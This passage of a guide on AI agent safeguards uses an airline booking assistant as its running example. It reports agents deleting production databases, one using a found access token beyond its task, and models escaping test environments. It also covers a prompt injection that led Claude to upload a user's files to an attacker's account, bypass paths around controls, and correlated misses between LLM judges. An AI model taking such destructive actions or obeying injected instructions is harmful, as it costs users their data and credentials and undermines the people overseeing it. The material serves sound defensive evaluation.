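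*guardscope*, published in November 2026, describes a way to measure coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's output can lead to an action and eight placements for a control, ranging from no control to one in the operating system's kernel. Three placements use a gateway, a program between the agent and the servers that provide its tools. The basic gateway handles only tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. The second adds a block on all other network connections, and the third also handles local tool servers. Three more placements are in the agent program: its own permission settings, those settings plus a gateway, and a policy engine.

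The table shows which paths each group should check, according to the analysis. "Depends" means the answer varies with the system's setup.

| Action path | Gateways | In the agent program | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the program's memory | No | Yes | No |
| Direct file or network operation by the program | No | No | Yes |
| Separate process started by a tool | No | Yes | Yes |
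| Direct network connection | Two of three block it | No | Yes |
| Request through a local helper program | No | No | Yes |
| Tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server through input and output pipes | One of three | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server through another channel | One of three | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that calls another tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
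| Task given to a scheduler | No | No | Depends |
| Process that continues after the call ends | No | No | Yes |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Two of three may block it | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the agent | No | No | Yes |

The measurement has two stages. In the static stage, researchers read a control's source code and predict which paths it can check, citing code as evidence for each prediction. In the second stage, a test program replays 15 fixed actions without a model, so every run is the same. Before the test starts, the control must refuse one action that its policy forbids, to show that it is working.

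During the run, the control logs its decisions while a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. An action counts as checked if it reached the control, as bypassed if it took effect without reaching it, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a closed network, blocked it. If the control logs a refusal, the kernel record must confirm that the action did not happen.

| Placement | Control tested | Checked | Bypassed | Prevented |
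|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 15 (100%) | 0 |
| Basic gateway | Microsoft's agent-os-kernel; agentgateway | HTTP tool calls only | All others | 0 |
| Gateway, other network access blocked | agent-os-kernel | HTTP tool calls only | The rest | 2 (13%) |
| Same, with local tool servers | agent-os-kernel | 7 (47%) | 6 (40%) | 2 (13%) |
| Permission settings | Pi, an agent program | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | 0 |
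| Permission settings and gateway | Pi with agent-os-kernel | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | 0 |
| Policy engine in the agent program | Pi | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | 0 |
| Kernel | ActPlane | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | 0 |

Some of these counts follow from the types of action that each control checked. *guardscope* does not report how many of the seven tool calls used HTTP, so exact shares can't be calculated for the first two gateways. Pi's policy engine and ActPlane each denied one of the seven actions they checked. A second agent program, OpenClaw, gave the same results as Pi with the basic gateway.

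The predictions held for the types of action tested. A control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions because it monitors only some kinds of kernel operation. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message.

The seven actions ActPlane did check are among the eight that bypassed Pi's permission settings, so the two controls combined should cover 14 of the 15, though nobody tested them together. *ActPlane* (2026) also reports that controls on tool calls miss many violations that happen inside another process. The kernel has much less information about each action, though. It can record that a process opened a file, but not which tool call or customer request led to it.

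The percentages come from 15 test actions that cover only four of the 15 paths, so they are not estimates for real traffic. The control may also have made the wrong decision on an action counted as "checked".

The airline mainly needs to know which programs can change a booking. If the model's Python scripts have a password for the booking database, they can change bookings without going through the gate. The airline can prevent this by giving write access only to the service behind the gate, so the database rejects changes from anywhere else. Metere's comparison of approved actions with actual changes can then reveal any other way around the gate that the airline overlooked.

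### When two safeguards miss the same thing

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same messages, both miss 5%, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, if both have miss rate p and the correlation between their misses is φ, the share that both miss is:

p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 harmful agent actions. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a set of fixed text patterns was paired with one judge, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected. Across six pairs of judges, the median correlation between errors was 0.43 when Yang counted sending an action to a human as a miss. With that correlation, the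 two filters described earlier would together miss about 2.3%, nine times the figure for independent errors.

A DeepSeek judge shared errors with the Claude and GPT judges about as often as the Claude judges did with each other, so using a second judge from another company did not make the errors independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

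Combining different kinds of check works better, but only if each can detect the failure. Yang's pattern matcher missed 53% of harmful actions involving cloud services and other areas its rules did not cover. In the airline case, an output filter misses every wrongful cancellation, so adding one to a gate that misses 5% still leaves 5% of them undetected. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks, and they would look for actions that get past both.

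False blocks also add up. If two filters each block 2% of legitimate messages and their errors are independent, together they block almost 4%.

### An acceptance test

Before launch, the airline should test the whole system by planting one failure for each row of its requirements list and naming the safeguard that should stop each one.

| Planted failure | Safeguard that must stop it | Evidence |
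|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the 72-hour-old booking | Consistency check | The log gives the age as the reason, and the booking is unchanged |
| Cancelling a stranger's hour-old booking | Permission check | The log gives ownership as the reason |
| A library contacting an outside test server | Sandbox | The server receives nothing |
| The split-payment bug in the refund code | Formal verification | The proof fails before deployment |
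| A reply with an invented rebooking offer | Hallucination detector | The detector flags the offer |
| A reply with a test card number | Output filter | The customer's copy lacks the digits |

Each test should name the safeguard it is checking, because otherwise it can pass when a different safeguard stops the call. Suppose the tester plants the false date on a booking that belongs to a different test account. The permission check stops the call and the booking stays in place, even if somebody forgot to install the consistency check. The test should count as passed only if the log shows that the expected safeguard stopped the call for the expected reason.

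The tester should then turn that safeguard off in a copy of the system and repeat the test. If the planted failure still does not get through, something else is stopping it or the test is faulty. Shaw's run with the weakened database likewise showed that the test could detect missing records. The airline should also make each check crash in turn to confirm that it fails open or closed as intended.

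The tester should submit the forbidden calls directly instead of waiting for the model to propose them, because a good model may decline to cancel the booking and leave the gate untested. The tester still needs to run a few full conversations to see what the model tells the customer after the gate rejects a call.

The person who designs the planted failures should work from the requirements list, not the code. Weng and colleagues used a similar separation, in which one AI agent worked out what each model call needed without access to the code, another extracted the checks in the code, and a third compared the two. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every expected requirement. Most of the gaps were harmless in practice, but 38 of the 60 exploitable weaknesses tested could be triggered, and enforcing the missing requirement stopped all 38.

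Stopping one planted failure shows that a safeguard can work, but not how often it misses. For the 24-hour rule, a few more cases just below, at and just above the limit are probably enough. A probabilistic check needs many different examples. It must stop 59 independent examples in a row for us to conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

The test should also include legitimate tasks, to measure how often the safeguards block them by mistake. Some should closely resemble the planted failures, such as cancelling a booking that really is an hour old. If 300 representative tasks produce no false blocks, the true false-block rate is probably below 1%.

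Finally, the airline needs **a separate audit of every rule**, because a good overall result can hide a bad rule, as it did with the baggage gate in Reddy and colleagues' study. When a system runs its rules in order and stops at the first rejection, as theirs did, the later rules never receive the calls that an earlier one blocks. The auditor should therefore run each rule separately on the same recorded calls and have staff judge its rejections and a sample of the calls it allowed.

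### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who did not build the system should ask to see:

- the requirements list, with a safeguard or an acknowledged gap for each item;
- every route by which a program can change a booking or send out data, and how the airline checked that the list is complete;
- the log entry and the final database state for each planted failure;
- the false blocks and misses for each rule;
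- the setting for what happens when each check breaks, with the test result;
- the assumptions behind each proof.

The airline should also state whether referring an action to a human counts as stopping it. In Yang's tests, one judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted as stops and 9.8% when they did not. Counting referrals as stops makes sense only if somebody reviews those actions before they take effect.

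The airline should repeat the affected tests whenever it changes a rule, prompt, tool or permission, and after any miss in live use. A new model needs a full retest because it may propose different actions and respond differently to rejections. A model change may not be obvious. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the model name recorded with each response, so the airline should log that name and retest when it changes.

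Safeguards also need retesting after operating system updates. In the *guardscope* experiments, ActPlane ran on one version of the Linux kernel but failed to load on two others.

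## What goes wrong when one safeguard stands in for another

In an acceptance test, testers plant failures on purpose, but in the five cases below, people found out only afterwards that a safeguard did not check what they had relied on it to check. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 incidents with AI agents, separates actual harm from attacks that were only demonstrated. By that standard, the two cases from Anthropic are demonstrations, while in the other three, people lost money, data or control of their accounts.

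### Files sent through an allowed address

Claude Cowork runs the model's code in a virtual machine, and a proxy lets traffic out only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. An outsider showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked perfectly, according to Anthropic, but the data still got out because the proxy checked only the destination, which was on its list.

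The developers had relied on the list of approved addresses to stop files from leaving. But approving an address allows every function available there, and the address involved here let a program upload files to any account. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped, because the system lacked a permission check on whose account the request used. Anthropic has since added this check through a proxy, which passes a request only if it carries the token that the virtual machine received for that session. The proxy therefore rejects the attacker's key. It has to run inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program.

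Anthropic also notes that the established isolation software held, while its own custom-built proxy failed. A reviewer with limited time should probably check custom-built components first.

### A harmful instruction from the user

In a test Anthropic staged in February 2026, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The system relied on a check of the user's intent instead of a limit on where credentials could be sent.

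The 25 runs show that the one success was not a fluke, but they all used the same prompt, so they can't be used to estimate how often Claude obeys harmful instructions in general. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked.

The prompt nearly caused a second problem. When staff shared it on Slack to discuss, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The staff added marker text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

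### The Instagram password resets

In June 2026, news organizations reported that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, which helps people who cannot log in. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents according to which about 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500.

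The assistant played a smaller part than the headlines suggested. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video from the hackers showed someone asking the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account.

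The hackers' video fits Meta's explanation, though Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary code rather than its AI product. The assistant accepted a request in plain language, and the system behind it sent the reset without comparing two addresses. A web form in front of the same code would have had the same flaw. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but attackers could have kept rephrasing them.

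The missing safeguard was a consistency check comparing the address in the request with the address on record. Permission checks could not replace it, because once attackers had reset the password, they could log in as the owner and pass every later permission check. Meta told Nebraska that it would fix the comparison before bringing the tool back.

### An answer that contradicted the policy

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused.

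Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. In effect, it relied on the link as a safeguard against a wrong answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

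A consistency check would have addressed the failure by comparing the answer's promise with the written policy before the customer received the answer. A source check might also have caught the failure if it had used the policy page as its source.

There is little evidence that the case involved AI hallucination, though it is often cited as an example. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. If the chatbot ran on a fixed script, it would have given the same wrong answer every time, and a detector based on repeated sampling would not have flagged it.

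### A deleted production database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how the coding agent Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of students' work in February 2026. He was using it to move a website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform tracks what it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old laptop.

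1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop.
3. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded reasonable, and Grigorev let it run.

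The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automatic backups, which Grigorev had counted on. AWS found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours later, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

The agent had permission for everything it did. As in the airline case, the reasoning was plausible but the facts behind it were wrong. A gate could have compared the resources to be deleted with the list of duplicates and rejected the command. AWS's deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on afterwards, would also have blocked an accidental deletion. He now runs Terraform commands himself, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and has a program restore one every night to check that it works.

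The agent had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Similar accidents happen in ordinary office work. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware).

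### Five mistaken inferences

Most of these failures involve reading more into a safeguard's result than the safeguard tested.

**A valid result can be mistaken for a true one.** A valid call has the right form, and a valid conclusion follows from its premises. Neither shows that the premises are true, as with the student's fake doctor's note. Valid code can also waste money. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 incidents with coding agents and found 48 that led to financial loss, mostly because an agent had set up more computing resources than necessary. The code in these cases passed its syntax checks. A reviewer can use the log to spot when a valid result has been mistaken for a true one. If the entry for an approved cancellation contains no value from the booking record, the check has only compared the customer's story with itself.

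**People read "verified" as "safe".** They verify one thing, such as a function or a connector, and then describe the whole system as verified. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector, which can pass every malware check and still load a document with planted instructions into the model's input. A tool on someone else's server can also change after a company has approved it. The warning sign is that nobody can produce the exact statement the engineers proved or tested, along with the version it applies to. For the airline's refund function, that statement would not mention the booking's age.

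**"Authorised" read as "correct".** In April 2026, a coding agent found an access token on a user's computer and used it to delete a production database hosted by Railway. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's interface carried out the request like any other because it was authenticated. The token gave access to the user's whole account, far more than the work required.

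This mistake is easy to overlook when nothing bad happens. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without approvals and could reach production databases. Two agents deleted tables there, but both tables turned out to be temporary ones the developer meant to rebuild. The company did not treat this as a security incident, although no control would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. A reviewer can find such gaps by testing the same caller with different objects. If the same customer's eligible and ineligible bookings both get "allow", with ownership as the only reason, the system has checked only authority.

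**A contained agent can still do harm.** Cowork's files left the sandbox through an address it was supposed to allow. An agent can also do damage inside the sandbox, for instance by ruining files in the folder it shares with the user. The sandbox may also have gaps its owners don't know about. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several incidents, which came to light in July and August 2026, in which models got out of test environments, often through an unintended internet connection or a configuration error. A warning sign is a list of allowed addresses that does not state what a program can do at each one, or with whose credentials.

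**A passed hallucination check can be mistaken for permission.** Suppose Instagram's assistant had written, "I've sent a code to the address you gave me." That would have been true and supported by the conversation, so a hallucination detector should pass it, even though sending the code was the problem. A reviewer should be suspicious if the record of an approved action contains a confidence score but no rule that allows the action.

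### Costs beyond the missed failure

A misplaced safeguard can leave a company worse off if people relax because of it. Suppose the airline's staff review proposed cancellations and catch 60 of every 100 forbidden ones. The airline then buys a detector that catches 30 of every 100, and ends the review on the grounds that the system now has guardrails. The number of forbidden cancellations that get through rises from 40 to 70 in every 100. If the airline had kept the review as well, and the two safeguards' errors were independent, only 28 would have got through.

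Some safeguards are meant to let people relax oversight. Anthropic offers a closed-off environment for Claude Code so that the agent can work without approvals, which is reasonable as long as the boundary protects against the harm in question. Grigorev relaxed oversight without such a boundary when he let the agent plan and run Terraform commands. He later described this as removing "the last safety layer". He had also never fully tested whether he could restore the backups.

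When people stop watching, they may also learn of the harm too late. The Instagram breach went on for more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and concluded that neither users nor agents reliably recognize the harm. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. People chose to report these cases, so ordinary mistakes are probably less serious on average.

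A wrong diagnosis also leads people to fix the wrong part of the system. If Meta had responded only by training its assistant to refuse suspicious requests more often, the code behind the assistant would still have sent reset links to strangers.

Finally, adding checks of the wrong kind blocks legitimate customers without stopping more forbidden actions. Suppose the airline runs five checks, each of which wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate cancellations. If their errors are independent, the airline refuses about 960 of every 10,000 customers who are entitled to cancel (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). If only one of the five checks reads the booking's age, the other four don't help stop the cancellation of the 72-hour-old booking.

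Duplicating the correct rule, for example in both the permission policy and the gate, also causes false blocks if someone relaxes only one copy.

### The case for overlap

A safeguard built for one purpose often helps with another, so strict separation between safeguards would also be a mistake. The hackers in the Instagram case said that their method failed against any account with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. That feature exists mainly to protect people whose passwords have been stolen, but here it also blocked an attack that Meta's missing comparison would have let through.

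Backups did something similar in the deletion cases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares Grigorev's accident and the one at Railway with an earlier one at Replit, which makes a coding agent. In all three cases, the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived because of a copy or rollback that the agent could not reach. Both examples support adding safeguards rather than replacing one with another, because Meta still had to fix its comparison and Grigorev still had to change how he deletes things.

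An airline with two engineers will probably look after one combined product, with one log and one set of alerts, better than six separate ones. Prasakis's informal survey of sandbox users suggests that safeguards that are awkward to install often go unused. Railway now offers agents a connection that combines short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of tools, which is safer than a token for the whole account. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". The checks in a combined product also share weaknesses, and a single crash may turn them all off.

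The strongest argument for an imperfect safeguard is that the alternative is often no safeguard at all. Claude Code's automatic mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, but it is meant partly for situations where a sandbox is unavailable. Stopping most of these actions is better than stopping none, as long as the false blocks are tolerable and the mode doesn't replace a better safeguard.

A safeguard that stops most attacks is less useful against someone who can keep trying. On a benchmark of prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, which is the relevant figure for a stray malicious document. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt, the success rate was 5% to 6%, which is more relevant to a determined attacker.

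### When a substitution is acceptable

One safeguard can replace another if it checks the facts that determine whether an action is allowed and intervenes before the harm occurs. The airline does not need a separate gate for the 24-hour limit if its permission policy, or the cancellation function itself, compares the recorded creation time with the current time. A fixed template for cancellation messages can replace a filter that checks them for card numbers, because the template has no field for a card number.

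A stricter safeguard can also replace a more precise one if the business can do without some functions. An assistant that only answers baggage questions needs no eligibility check if it can't access the cancellation tool. This works until someone gives it that access, so the airline should record why it left out the check.

If the harm is reversible, being able to undo an action can partly make up for a weak check beforehand. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours, whether a person or a program requested the deletion. This helps when the owner is likely to notice the deletion within two days, but not with leaks of personal data, which nobody can take back, or a refund that a dishonest customer has already spent.

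A weaker substitute may also be acceptable temporarily. Suppose the airline wants to launch its assistant before the gate is ready. It could have an LLM judge examine each proposed cancellation alongside the booking record, let the assistant complete only those with refunds below €100, and send the rest to staff. The judge will miss some forbidden cancellations, so someone in the fares department should accept that loss in writing, with a date by which the gate must replace the judge.

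In every case, the airline should rerun the relevant acceptance test with the original safeguard turned off to see whether the substitute stops the planted failure.
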